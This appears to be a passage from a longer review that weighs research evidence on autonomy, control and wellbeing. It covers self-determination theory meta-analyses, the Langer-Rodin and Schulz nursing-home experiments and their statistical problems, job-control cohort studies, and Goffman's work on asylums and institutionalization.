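Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. In a questionnaire Chen and colleagues published in 2015, people score higher on autonomy satisfaction if they agree that they feel choice and freedom in what they do, or that their decisions reflect what they really want. They score higher on autonomy frustration if they agree that most of what they do feels like something they have to do, or that they feel pressured to do too many things.

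Need satisfaction and need frustration are scored separately because a need can go unmet without anyone thwarting it. A retired man whose sister plans his days may feel he has little choice but feel no pressure. If she stops speaking to him whenever he objects, she is frustrating his need for autonomy. According to Vite and colleagues, low satisfaction may only deprive people of good outcomes such as enjoyment, whereas frustration can bring on bad ones such as depression.

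Howard, Slemp and Wang describe thwarting in the classroom as teachers issuing commands, scolding, intimidating, or using prizes and punishments to get compliance. Some teachers show warmth only when a student meets their goals, which self-determination theorists call conditional regard. A teacher may do some of these things and also explain lessons and listen to objections, so students can report a lot of both support and thwarting.

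The effect on wellbeing therefore depends largely on whether a benevolent authority leaves people's need for autonomy unmet or actively frustrates it. Many studies can't show which is happening because a low satisfaction score could mean either. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan point to newer questionnaires that measure unfulfilled needs separately from frustrated ones.

### What the large syntheses found

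Few theories in psychology have generated as much data as self-determination theory. Ryan and colleagues reviewed 60 meta-analyses and concluded that need satisfaction goes with wellbeing and need frustration with ill-being, broadly as the theory predicts. Ryan is one of the theory's founders, but the review includes its full data, so other researchers can check the figures.

Slemp and colleagues combined 4,561 effect sizes from 881 samples (443,556 people) to examine how wellbeing relates to support from managers, teachers, parents, coaches, doctors and friends. People who reported more support for their needs also reported much higher wellbeing, more need satisfaction and less frustration. The link with performance was small to moderate. Support for competence and relatedness helped explain need satisfaction even after the researchers accounted for autonomy support, so some of the benefits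 attributed to autonomy support in studies that measure it alone may come from warmth and good guidance.

Howard, Slemp and Wang pooled 8,693 correlations from 637 samples, covering 388,912 students. Students with supportive teachers tended to be more engaged, perform better and have higher wellbeing, while the opposite was mostly true of students whose teachers thwarted their needs. The researchers were unsure how much each type of support or thwarting adds to the others. Vite and colleagues analysed 90 reports on schoolchildren, using measures of the children's own sense of autonomy instead of their teachers' behaviour. Children whose need for autonomy was satisfied tended to have higher wellbeing and less ill-being, and frustration of that need was linked to the reverse.

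The most recent synthesis, Hagger and McAnally Star's (2026) *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, used 192 studies to test a model of motivation at work. In the model, a supportive manager satisfies employees' needs, which makes their motivation more autonomous and in turn leads to more engagement and less burnout. The pooled data fitted the model, but the strength of these effects varied with the type of work, the type of employee and the country.

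Whether a link is "strong" depends on the convention used. Under Jacob Cohen's long-standing thresholds, a correlation is large if it is 0.50 or more. Ryan and colleagues, like Bradshaw and colleagues in their work on care homes, favour more recent benchmarks under which 0.30 is large.

### Experiments that give or withhold choice

Correlations cannot show that autonomy causes wellbeing, but experiments can come closer. The most common kind gives some people a choice and others none. In 1978 Zuckerman and colleagues let one group pick three of six puzzles and decide how to divide their time among them. Each person in this group was matched with a partner who was assigned the same puzzles and times. In a free period afterwards, the people who had chosen spent longer on the puzzles than their partners did.

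Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled 41 studies of this kind in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*. Choice increased intrinsic motivation by *d* = 0.30 or 0.36, depending on the statistical model. Published studies found roughly twice the effect of unpublished ones (0.41 against 0.20), which suggests that disappointing results often go unpublished. When Patall and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have found, the overall effect shrank by about a third.

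The biggest effect (*d* = 0.59) came from choices that made no difference to the task itself, such as picking names for a reading exercise. Choosing between whole activities had a much smaller effect (*d* = 0.16). This pattern fits poorly with self-determination theory, because its theorists expect choices to matter most when they reflect a person's values and goals. However, the difference between the two effects was reliable under only one of the two statistical models.

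Patall and colleagues also looked at experiments that came closer to taking a choice away. People in the comparison group knew they were not getting their choice, and some had stated a preference that the experimenter ignored. Under one model, choice had a larger effect against this group (0.43) than against people who simply had no choice (0.28). Under the other model, the effects were almost identical (0.42 and 0.43). The experiments therefore provide little evidence that being refused a choice is worse than never having one.

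Moller, Deci and Ryan found in 2006 that people persisted longer on a later task after a free choice than after one in which the experimenter nudged them towards an option while telling them the choice was theirs. This supports the theory's claim that the feeling of pressure matters more than the number of options.

Later research suggests that choice has smaller benefits than it first appeared. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) combined 52 results from experiments on learning physical skills. In one experiment, people threw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. Some could ask for feedback whenever they liked, and each was matched with a partner who got feedback on the same schedule without asking. Across the 52 results, choice seemed to improve learning by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. After the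 researchers corrected for the selective reporting of successful results, the estimate fell to 0.11. Larger experiments with analysis plans registered in advance found no benefit.

A second analysis, *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs* (McKay, Bacelar and colleagues, 2023), again found that the published literature had greatly exaggerated the benefit, with a corrected estimate of only 0.03. These experiments tested how well people learn physical skills such as throwing a ball, not how much they enjoy a task such as a puzzle, so the results do not overturn those of Patall and colleagues. But both sets of experiments share a design and a theory, and selective reporting may also have affected the older studies of motivation.

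The studies also rarely measured anything close to wellbeing. Patall and colleagues found one sample that measured satisfaction, where choice had almost no effect (*d* = 0.08), and three that measured pressure or tension, where the average effect was close to zero. Medical and health trials have tested choices with more at stake, such as which treatment to have. People who could choose dropped out about a third less often than those who could not, but across 11 trials the two groups' mood afterwards was practically the same.

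### Whether losing autonomy causes the harm

In most studies in the large syntheses, people rate both their autonomy and their wellbeing. Someone in a good mood may rate her manager, her freedom and her life highly, even if none of them affects the others. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring both in the same way can change the size of an effect. Slemp and colleagues found that some links weakened as the time between the two measurements grew. This could happen because passing moods had inflated the links, or because a real effect faded.

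The questionnaires also overlap in content. On Chen and colleagues' questionnaire, people score higher on autonomy if they agree that they have been doing what really interests them. On the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard mood questionnaire, they score higher on positive mood if they say they have been feeling interested. Some of the correlation between the two scores comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

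Greater wellbeing may also lead to more autonomy. A teacher may find it easier to relax the rules for a cheerful, hard-working class. Howard, Slemp and Wang found that teachers and parents with higher wellbeing seemed more supportive, so a happy household might produce both the support and the child's happiness. They accept that they cannot establish from correlations which comes first.

Experiments that took autonomy away from people for years might reduce these problems, but no ethics committee would allow them. The people in the syntheses are mostly students, employees, athletes and patients. An employee with an overbearing manager still decides where to live and whom to marry, and can usually resign. Correlations among such employees are weak evidence about people who have lost control of all these things at once, such as prisoners.

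Self-determination theorists answer that their evidence goes beyond one-time questionnaires, and they point mainly to trials in which researchers train teachers, doctors or coaches to be more supportive. *Self determination theory interventions for health behavior change* (Sheeran, Wright and colleagues, 2020) pooled 65 randomized tests of programmes based on the theory and found an average improvement of *d* = 0.23 in behaviour such as exercise. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2021) also found small gains in psychological health. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan report that bullying fell in Korean secondary school classes whose teachers Cheon and colleagues had trained to support autonomy.

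This is better evidence of cause, but the programmes typically add several kinds of support at once. A doctor who learns to explain a treatment and ask about a patient's worries probably also becomes warmer and clearer. The trials also add support for people who already have a good deal of freedom. We can't infer from a small benefit of adding more how much harm would follow from removing nearly all of it. That harm could be far greater if autonomy resembles a vitamin.

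Some researchers have used measures other than self-reports. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan describe studies of athletes' heart rhythms under controlling coaches and of brain activity during autonomous learning. The heart-rhythm results were more varied than the researchers had expected from the theory. In another study, brain responses to feedback did not always match how frustrated people said they were.

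A more direct test of whether autonomy is a need is to look for people with high wellbeing and low autonomy. If autonomy is necessary for wellbeing, there should be very few of them. Olafsen and Marescaux applied this test to three samples of employees and generally found that wellbeing required both autonomy satisfaction and an absence of autonomy frustration, though results varied between workplaces. Relatedness, another need in the theory, was not consistently necessary. This method suits the theory's claim better than an average correlation does, but overlap between the questions about autonomy and wellbeing could make exceptions look rarer than they are.

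In *Why we need a living meta-analysis of self-determination theory*, Howard and Slemp (2026) propose to deal with unpublished results by putting every finding into one public database. It already holds about 30,000 effects from more than 2,000 articles, and they hope to use it to test whether the needs are universal. A complete database would correct for missing studies, but if most of its entries are correlations between questionnaires, it will have the same weaknesses as those correlations.

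There is very strong evidence that autonomy and wellbeing are correlated, and the trials make it likely that supporting people's autonomy does them some good. The claim that a lasting loss of autonomy causes serious harm rests much more on self-determination theory itself.

### Benevolent control that people endorse or resent

Suppose the manager of a care home makes every important decision for the residents, and makes it well. One resident understands the manager's reasons and is glad to leave these decisions to someone else. Because she endorses how the decisions are made, self-determination theory predicts that she need not suffer from her lack of control, as long as she also has things to do that she is good at and people who care about her.

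Her neighbour gets the same food, medicine and kindness but thinks he should make the decisions. The theory predicts that his need for autonomy will be frustrated, which puts him at risk of distress as well as a loss of enjoyment. He may also resist. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that when people have an option taken away that they thought they had, they value it more and try to get it back. Making better decisions for this resident would not remove his grievance, and if the manager showed him affection only when he stopped complaining, she would thwart his autonomy further.

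A third resident tells visitors that she is happy with the arrangement because it would be ungrateful to object after all the manager has done for her. She sounds like the first resident, but she agrees out of guilt, so the theory classes her motivation as introjected and predicts that she will fare worse. Anyone who provides people with everything they need could easily create this kind of pressure unintentionally.

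Deci and Ryan's theory does not predict how many people would respond in each of these ways, but it suggests that an authority could win more genuine endorsement by giving reasons, listening to objections and avoiding threats. An authority could do all of that while keeping every important decision for itself. If people came to accept its reasons as their own, they would be autonomous by the theory's definition.

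## Control and survival in nursing homes and long-term studies

Staff set the daily timetable for many nursing-home residents, so homes are a natural place to test whether giving people more control benefits them. Psychologists ran two such experiments in the 1970s. One seemed to halve the death rate, and according to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States now teaches it.

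### Two speeches and a plant

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing home residents decline partly because they live in a "virtually decision-free environment". If so, giving them decisions to make might reverse some of the decline. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers picked two floors with similar residents at a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and chose at random which floor would get more responsibility. The fourth floor, with 47 residents, got it, and the second floor, with 44, served as the comparison.

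The home's administrator called a meeting on each floor and told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their furniture and spend their time. They could each choose a small plant to look after themselves, or refuse one. They could also see a film on either of two nights the following week, or stay away.

On the second floor, the administrator said it was the staff's job to make residents happy. A nurse handed each resident a plant and said the nurses would water it. The film was on the same two nights, but staff would tell residents which night to attend. The home already let residents on both floors do most of what the administrator mentioned in the speeches, so the treatment probably changed their perceived control more than their actual control.

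A research assistant questioned residents one week before the meetings and again three weeks after them. Nurses rated how happy, alert, sociable and active the residents on their own floor were. Langer and Rodin did not tell the nurses their hypothesis, but nurses who watered the residents' plants would have known how their floor was being treated.

Nurses rated 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents as improved overall after three weeks, compared with 21 per cent on the second floor. More fourth-floor residents went to the film. Ten fourth-floor residents and one second-floor resident entered a competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. Residents' own reports changed much less. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The World Database of Happiness lists scores for only 45 people, about half of the residents.

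The nurses also judged that 71 per cent of the second-floor residents had become more debilitated over the three weeks. Hearing that the staff would take care of everything may have discouraged them. Langer and Rodin had no untreated group, so they could not tell how much of the gap between the floors came from helping one group and how much from harming the other.

### The deaths and the correction

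Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the surviving fourth-floor residents as more active and sociable. Seven of the 47 fourth-floor residents (15 per cent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 (30 per cent) on the second floor. In the 18 months before the experiment, about 25 per cent of the home's residents had died.

On the fourth floor, 7 residents died and 40 survived, so the odds of dying were 0.175. On the second floor, 13 died and 31 survived, so the odds were 0.419, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4. This is a big difference, but it depends on very few people. If three of the second-floor deaths had happened on the fourth floor instead, the death rates would have been 21 per cent on the fourth floor and 23 per cent on the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the data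 are consistent with a large benefit, no effect, or even slight harm.

Rodin and Langer originally reported a *z* of 3.14 for the difference in deaths, which means the difference was 3.14 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 2 of every 1,000 experiments. But they had miscalculated, and they published a correction in 1978. Christopher Green, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, described the correction to a mailing list for psychology teachers. Green (2014), in *Psych science*, gives the corrected *z* as 1.74, for which *p* is 0.08, above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Green also ran a standard chi-square test on the raw numbers of deaths, which was not significant either.

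According to the correction, as quoted in McKnight's, a trade publication for the care industry, "a more cautious interpretation of the mortality findings than originally given is necessary". McKnight's also reports that in 2014 the psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the experiment but only six of the correction. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still describes the experiment as classic work that demonstrated the health benefits of giving residents more discretion.

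The corrected *p* of 0.08 doesn't show that the treatment had no effect on mortality. The death rates are the same as before the correction, and the experiment was too small to reveal whether the treatment affected them. Some critics therefore go too far the other way. Coyne writes that the effect "disappeared" in the correction, and Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that there was no true effect.

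### Why assigning whole floors matters

Even the corrected figure is too favourable, because it was calculated as if the researchers had assigned 91 residents individually, when they had assigned two whole floors. Hall points out that one floor might have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff. The home gave people whichever rooms were free, which made a difference in fitness less likely. But if one floor was going to have fewer deaths anyway, it had an even chance of getting the treatment.

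Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of a result:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups. If ρ is zero, grouping makes no difference. The effective number of independent participants is the actual number divided by the design effect. The corrected *z* is the original *z* divided by the square root of the design effect.

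In this experiment *m* averages 45.5. If ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 44.5 × 0.01, or about 1.4.

| Similarity within floors (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent residents | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91 | 1.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 63 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 1.9 | 48 | 1.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Nobody knows ρ for the home in Hamden, and researchers cannot calculate it from the data because each treatment had only one floor, so any difference between the floors might be due to the treatment. The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since two floors are too few for the usual *p*-values to be reliable.

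Evidence from other homes suggests that ρ is unlikely to be zero. *Mortality in nursing home residents* followed 690 residents for three years, during which about 32 per cent died each year, and found higher death rates on larger wards. *Patient Peer Effects* (Cheng and Hackmann, 2026) used records of more than 2.5 million stays in American nursing homes to compare people whose room depended on what was available when they arrived. Having a roommate with dementia instead of no roommate raised the risk of dying within 90 days by 1.1 percentage points. Two or three disruptive residents on one floor could therefore have affected their neighbours' survival.

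### Visits that residents could control

Richard Schulz's experiment, also published in 1976, matched the yoked design more closely. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups of ten. College students visited three of the groups for about two months.

Residents in one group decided how often a student visited and how long the student stayed. A second group got as many visits, of the same length, and knew when to expect them but could not change them. A third group got the same amount of company from students who came unannounced. The remaining ten residents had no visits.

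Residents who controlled a student's visits ended up healthier, more active and more positive than those whose student came unannounced. Residents who knew when the student would come but had no control over the visits did just as well, so control had no measurable benefit beyond predictability. With ten people in each group, though, Schulz could easily have missed a modest difference. Residents with unannounced visitors fared no better than those with no visitors, so company alone did not explain the benefit.

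Knowing the timetable is what Averill called cognitive control. A resident who knows what will happen on Thursday can look forward to it and prepare for it. She may find an institution that makes every decision but keeps to its timetable much easier to live in than one that acts without warning.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment and published the results in 1978. The two groups that had benefited had declined steeply in health and zest for life once the visits stopped, and were now, if anything, worse off than the residents who had received no visits. The other two groups had stayed about the same.

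Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the two experiments had different long-term results because they gave residents different reasons for their good fortune. Langer and Rodin had told residents that they were capable of running their own lives, which remained true after the researchers left. Schulz's residents could control or predict one pleasant thing, visits from students, and those visits ended. This explanation is plausible, but Schulz and Hanusa proposed it after seeing the results, and it assumes that the benefit in Hamden lasted. Schulz's residents also lost a regular visitor when they lost control, just as care-home residents lost both visitors and choices during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

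With ten residents per group, a few who became seriously ill could account for much of the decline. Still, the follow-up suggests that people used to having a say may suffer more when they lose it than people who never had one.

### Later trials

Few researchers have repeated either experiment closely. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who got a message about personal control, along with real opportunities to use it, with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. A study that small can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, which are far larger than those of most psychological treatments.

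Three decades after Langer and Rodin's study, *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, the plan for a Danish trial, noted that no one had studied whether activities tailored to residents' own wishes could make them feel more autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues still found few such trials when they searched for them in 2022.

Larger trials of related programmes have had disappointing results. In New Zealand, *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls* randomly assigned whole care homes and followed residents for a year. Staff in the treatment homes helped each resident choose a goal and built activities towards it into the day. A resident who wanted to walk to the garden might practise standing up from a chair. The programme had no overall effect. Residents with normal cognition may have kept more of their physical function,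 but those with cognitive impairment became more likely to be depressed. Pursuing a goal could discourage someone who keeps forgetting it or can no longer reach it.

In Perth, Australia, *A Cluster-Randomised Trial of Staff Education to Improve the Quality of Life* covered 351 people with cognitive impairment in 39 facilities and allowed for clustering in its analysis. Training staff and doctors did not improve residents' ratings of their own quality of life. Four weeks after the training, ratings were higher in trained facilities where at least half the staff had attended a session, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main result. The trial did not test choice directly, but it illustrates how hard it is to change residents' lives by training staff and doctors.

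Redesigning the whole home has had more encouraging results. Green House homes replace long corridors with small households of about ten people, who have private rooms and much more say over their daily routine. Kane, Lum and colleagues (2007) compared residents of the first four such houses, in Mississippi, with residents of two conventional homes. Green House residents reported a better quality of life on several measures, and their care was at least as good. *Green House Adoption and Nursing Home Quality* compared 15 organizations that had adopted the model with 223 matched nursing homes that had not. Residents of the new houses had fewer hospital readmissions and pressure ulcers, and fewer of them were confined to bed. The organizations as a whole did not show these gains, possibly because residents who remained in the older buildings did worse.

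Neither comparison was randomized, and Green Houses differ in more than the control they give residents. Residents also get their own bathroom, a nearby kitchen and a small team of staff who know them. If they do better, control over daily choices, such as when to have breakfast, may be a minor part of the reason.

Surveys do find that residents with more say tend to be better off. Lee, Kim and An (2020, *Does Nursing Home Residents' Right to Self-Determination Improve Their Quality of Life*) questioned 332 residents of 20 Korean homes. Those with more self-determination in their daily care reported a higher quality of life, after accounting for depression, social networks and the help they needed. As with schoolchildren and their teachers, though, a higher quality of life may instead lead to more self-determination.

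### Job control and heart disease

Cohort studies are large enough to detect modest effects on health. The best known is Whitehall II, which has followed 10,308 British civil servants since the 1980s. Participants reported how much say they had in what they did at work and how they did it, and personnel managers separately rated many of the same jobs. In 1997, Hans Bosma and colleagues reported that people who had low job control on two occasions three years apart were more likely to develop heart disease than people who had high control both times (odds ratio 1.93, confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77).

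Low-ranking civil servants have less control at work, but they also earn less and smoke more. Bosma and colleagues still found a link between low control and heart disease after adjusting for rank, the usual risk factors and a general tendency to see things negatively. They also found it when they used managers' ratings of control, which an employee's mood could not have affected.

Later research suggests a smaller effect. In 2012, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined data on 197,473 people in 13 European cohorts to study job strain, which means heavy demands and little control at work. People with job strain developed heart disease at a rate 23 per cent higher than other workers (a hazard ratio of 1.23). If 15 in every 1,000 workers without job strain developed heart disease over ten years, about 18 in every 1,000 with job strain would. The hazard ratio was 1.43 in previously published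 data and 1.16 in unpublished data, which suggests that the early literature exaggerated the risk.

Undiagnosed heart disease could make people feel less in control and later fall ill. When Kivimäki and colleagues excluded the first few years of follow-up, when this effect should be strongest, the link between job strain and heart disease did not weaken, which makes reverse causation less likely. It is still hard to say how much of the risk comes from low control, because job strain also includes heavy demands, and strained workers differ from others in ways that questionnaires don't fully measure.

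### When illness takes away control

The same problem is harder to deal with in studies of older people. Suppose that 500 people in a cohort of 1,000 are seriously ill, and that 40 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy die within five years, regardless of how much control they have. Suppose also that 400 of the ill people and 100 of the healthy ones have little control over their lives. Among the 500 people with little control, 170 will die (160 ill and 10 healthy), or 34 per cent. Among the other 500, 80 will die (40 ill and 40 healthy), or 16 per cent. Lack of control would appear to roughly double the risk of death, although it has no effect on survival in this example.

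Adjusting for illness would remove this false effect, but if low control makes people ill and the illness then kills them, the adjustment also hides part of the real effect.

After adjustment, the link between perceived control and survival is usually modest. In a 2010 study of about 19,000 people in Norfolk, England, Paul Surtees and colleagues found that each standard deviation decrease in sense of mastery was associated with a roughly 10% higher risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* found that perceived control and wealth each independently predicted survival, even in a country with an extensive welfare state.

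The link may disappear near the end of life. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found that very old people who believed they controlled their lives survived no longer than others. It also found signs that fatalism, the belief that events depend on chance, might be protective. The researchers speculate that accepting limited opportunities to act may help people at that age. They also cite a German study in which perceived control predicted survival much less well among people whose life satisfaction was falling fast. Believing in their own control may help people little when their efforts no longer change their circumstances.

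Being active may matter more to survival than having control. *Social engagement within the facility increased life expectancy in nursing home residents* followed 382 Madrid residents who had no severe impairments at the start. After adjusting for illness and disability, the researchers estimated that the risk of dying within five years was 18 percentage points lower for highly engaged residents than for the least engaged, with a plausible range of 3 to 34 points. Moderately engaged residents had no clear advantage. Langer and Rodin's treatment led residents to attend films and competitions, so even if it prolonged their lives, company and exercise could have been responsible.

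Long-term illness is less likely to confound the evidence on mood, because researchers can compare the same person on different days. Cerino, Mogle and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Perceived Control Over Daily Stress*, interviewed 1,047 American adults on eight consecutive days in about 2008 and again in about 2017. Participants' sense of control over daily stress fell over the decade. They were in a better mood on days when they felt more control. Age, income and chronic illnesses hardly change from day to day, so they cannot explain the difference in mood, although the stresses that people find controllable may also be milder.

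Giving frail people some say, or at least telling them what will happen and when, probably makes them more active and cheerful for a few weeks. Researchers have not established that it helps them live longer. The evidence that control affects physical health now comes mainly from the cohort studies, which suggest a modest effect among people who mostly still ran their own lives outside work.

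## How asylums and prisons change the people who live in them

For years, other people may decide when prisoners and long-stay psychiatric patients get up, what they eat, whom they live with and when they can leave. In the 1950s, several sociologists and psychiatrists came to think this life made people passive and dependent. Researchers have since followed patients discharged from closing hospitals and prisoners serving long sentences, and have mostly found less lasting damage than the earlier writers expected.

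### Goffman's total institution

The sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year in the mid-1950s at St. Elizabeths, a psychiatric hospital of about 7,000 patients in Washington, DC. He worked as an aide to the athletic director, and only a few administrators knew he was there to study the hospital. In *Asylums* (1961), which *Extracts from Erving Goffman* reproduces in part, he called it a total institution, meaning a place where many people in the same situation live and work together under formal rules, cut off from wider society for a long time. Prisons, barracks, boarding schools, old people's homes and monasteries also fitted his definition.

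Most people sleep, work and relax in different places, with different companions and under different authorities, so a woman with a bullying boss can go home in the evening. In a total institution, a single authority runs every part of the inmates' lives according to one plan. Officials set the timetable, and inmates do everything in a large group whose members all get the same treatment. The staff go home after their shifts, and staff and inmates tend to see each other through hostile stereotypes.

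Goffman thought admission stripped people of whatever had supported their sense of who they were, a process he called mortification. *Total institutions* (Jones and Fowles, 1984) describes how staff may take away a newcomer's clothes and comb, give him a number, shave his head and make him bathe in front of others. He also loses his roles, so that a father and bricklayer becomes only a patient. Some of these losses are permanent. Goffman points out that an inmate may never make up the years he would have spent courting, raising children or getting on at work, in a passage quoted in Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions*.

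Staff then keep order through what Goffman called the privilege system, in which they reward obedience and punish disobedience. Rewards such as a light for a cigarette would seem petty outside, but they matter a great deal to inmates who have to beg for them. Jones and Fowles add that staff may leave the rules vague, so that inmates break them without knowing, and may tell inmates little about what will happen to them. This secrecy could itself do harm, since in Schulz's retirement-home experiment, residents who only knew when a visitor was coming did as well as those who chose the time.

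Inmates respond in several ways, and the same person may try more than one. Some withdraw from everyone around them, and others fight the system. Some become "colonized". Goffman used the word for inmates who build a fairly contented life out of what the institution offers, but Jones and Fowles take it to mean paying lip service to the rules. Converts accept the staff's view of them and try to be model inmates. Many people find unauthorized ways to get what they want, which Goffman called secondary adjustments. At St. Elizabeths, some patients sold sweets and cigarettes, and others found corners of the grounds where staff rarely bothered them.

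Jones and Fowles stress that the total institution is an ideal type, a simplified model for comparing real institutions, and that none is likely to match it exactly. Goffman's account is therefore a good guide to what an institution can take from people, but it can't establish how often this happens or how much it harms them.

### Patients' own accounts

Goffman set out to describe the hospital as patients experienced it, but *Asylums* contains no sign that he interviewed them systematically. The psychiatrist Matthew Gambino looked for their views in the hospital's records. *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States* describes two newspapers that patients started in the 1940s and a dozen patient governments that had formed by 1956. Goffman dismissed patient government as another way for officials to extend their control. Like the residents'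 council in Ruth's nursing home, the patients could only petition, but they sometimes succeeded. In the 1960s, those in the forensic division, which held people sent by the courts, persuaded the hospital to relax its visiting rules and open a lending library.

Patients at St. Elizabeths disagreed about the hospital. "When I dance," one told a journalist, "I'm somebody." Another wrote of living where "they pray for the dead / and bury the living". Gambino accepts that patients on the worst wards were unlikely to dance or write for a newspaper, and that their lives may have been much as Goffman described. St. Elizabeths spent more on each patient than nearly any other American public hospital, so conditions elsewhere were probably worse.

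In *Remembering Erving Goffman*, the sociologist David Mechanic (1989) writes that surveys of patients have consistently failed to support Goffman's bleak picture. He describes a study in which Lawrence Linn asked 185 patients whether friends or family had betrayed them by bringing them to hospital, as Goffman had suggested. Three-quarters said no. In other surveys, many patients said the hospital had helped them or given them a refuge, and some from poor backgrounds found it less coercive than their ordinary lives. Mechanic warns that patients may hide their feelings from an interviewer. Most of Linn's patients had also arrived within the previous 48 hours, so their answers are not evidence about the effects of staying for years.

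Mechanic also suspects that Goffman, an independent-minded professor, found the hospital's regimentation more oppressive than many patients did. Goffman reportedly said, after someone close to him became mentally ill, that he would now have written a very different book. Other researchers who studied St. Elizabeths about 20 years after he did still found institutionalization there, but *Asylums revisited* suggests that it may be the best approach for some patients.

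### How dependence might develop

Doctors worried about comfortable institutions long before Goffman. *The Case of the Neurasthenic* (1919) warned that sanatoria, where staff arranged every detail of a patient's life, could "cure the body at the expense of the character". The article contains no data, and its complaints about pampered soldiers are as much moral as medical.

In *Institutional Neurosis* (1959), the British psychiatrist Russell Barton proposed a diagnosis for patients who were apathetic and submissive, showed no initiative, and had lost interest in anything that did not affect them immediately. Some did not resent even harsh or unfair orders. Some also had a characteristic posture and gait. Barton was unsure of the cause, but associated the condition with idleness, bossy or brutal staff, drugs, the ward atmosphere, and the loss of friends, possessions, contact with the outside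 world and prospects of a life there.

Only some of these factors involve a loss of control, and they tend to occur together. In a later hospital study, also called *Institutional neurosis* (Jha, 1972), 15 women and six men had at least one visit in their first six months. In the six months before the study, the number had fallen to two for each sex. Jha adds that many people in institutions never develop the condition, while hermits and pensioners who live alone probably have similar symptoms. If so, isolation or having nothing to do might be enough to cause it. Many long-stay patients also had schizophrenia, which can itself make people apathetic and withdrawn. John Wing and George Brown tackled this problem by comparing three hospitals.

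In *Pains of Imprisonment*, a chapter of his 1958 study of a New Jersey prison, the American sociologist Gresham Sykes described the loss of autonomy as one of five pains, alongside the loss of liberty, possessions, sexual relationships with women and personal safety. Prisoners could not decide when to eat, when to sleep or what work to do. Sykes thought this reduced grown men to the dependence of children, especially when officers refused to explain their orders. Long-term prisoners may give the loss of autonomy less weight than Sykes did. When one group rated their own problems, they ranked missing someone as the most severe, followed by the feeling that their lives were being wasted.

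Together, these writers suggest how an institution could make someone dependent. Suppose a man of 25 enters a long-stay ward, where nurses choose his clothes, cook his meals and tell him when to wash. He no longer shops, cooks or catches buses, so he gets worse at them. When he asks to go out alone, a nurse ignores him or writes down that he is restless, and eventually he stops asking. After ten years he relies on the ward's routine to get through the day, and the thought of having his own flat frightens him.

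The man might also have stopped asking because the nurses treat him better when he keeps quiet. If they ignore his requests, asking makes no difference and ΔP is zero, as it was for the yoked dogs. But if asking gets him into trouble, he can avoid it by keeping quiet, so he has some control over how the nurses treat him. In *Caregiver perspectives on patient capacities and institutional pathways*, forensic psychiatric staff said that patients who did not comply routinely faced tighter restrictions, which set back their progress and lengthened their stay. A patient in that position may look helpless when he has learned how to get out sooner. His passivity should then fade once he lives somewhere that rewards initiative.

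If institutions make people dependent, those who stay longest should fare worst. *Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad*, a recent review, links longer hospital stays to worse outcomes, but hospitals also keep their most severely ill patients longest. Studies of patients after they leave provide a better test.

### When the asylums closed

In the 1980s, health authorities in London decided to close two Victorian asylums, Friern and Claybury, and the psychiatrist Julian Leff formed the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) to study the closures. TAPS assessed about 700 long-stay patients without dementia before the move and followed them for five years. In *The most important things I have learnt in my career* (Leff, 2017), Leff recalls that the hospitals' nurses thought only a third of the patients could live outside. Before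 the move, a third of patients wanted to leave, a third wanted to stay and a third were unsure.

The patients whom staff judged suitable for sheltered homes adapted well. A year later, 84 per cent wanted to stay where they were. Many who had been unwilling or unsure about leaving must therefore have come to prefer their new homes, although they may simply not have wanted to move again. Leff concluded that staff are often more institutionalized than patients. Claybury's consultants went on strike for six months to try to stop the closure.

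TAPS also compared 494 discharged patients with 279 similar patients who were likely to remain in hospital for at least another year. *Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions* found no difference in death rates after a year. The discharged patients had more friends and lived under far fewer restrictions. Only six became homeless and two went to prison. Yet *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital*, which summarizes the project, reports few differences between the groups in individual patients' clinical and social outcomes.

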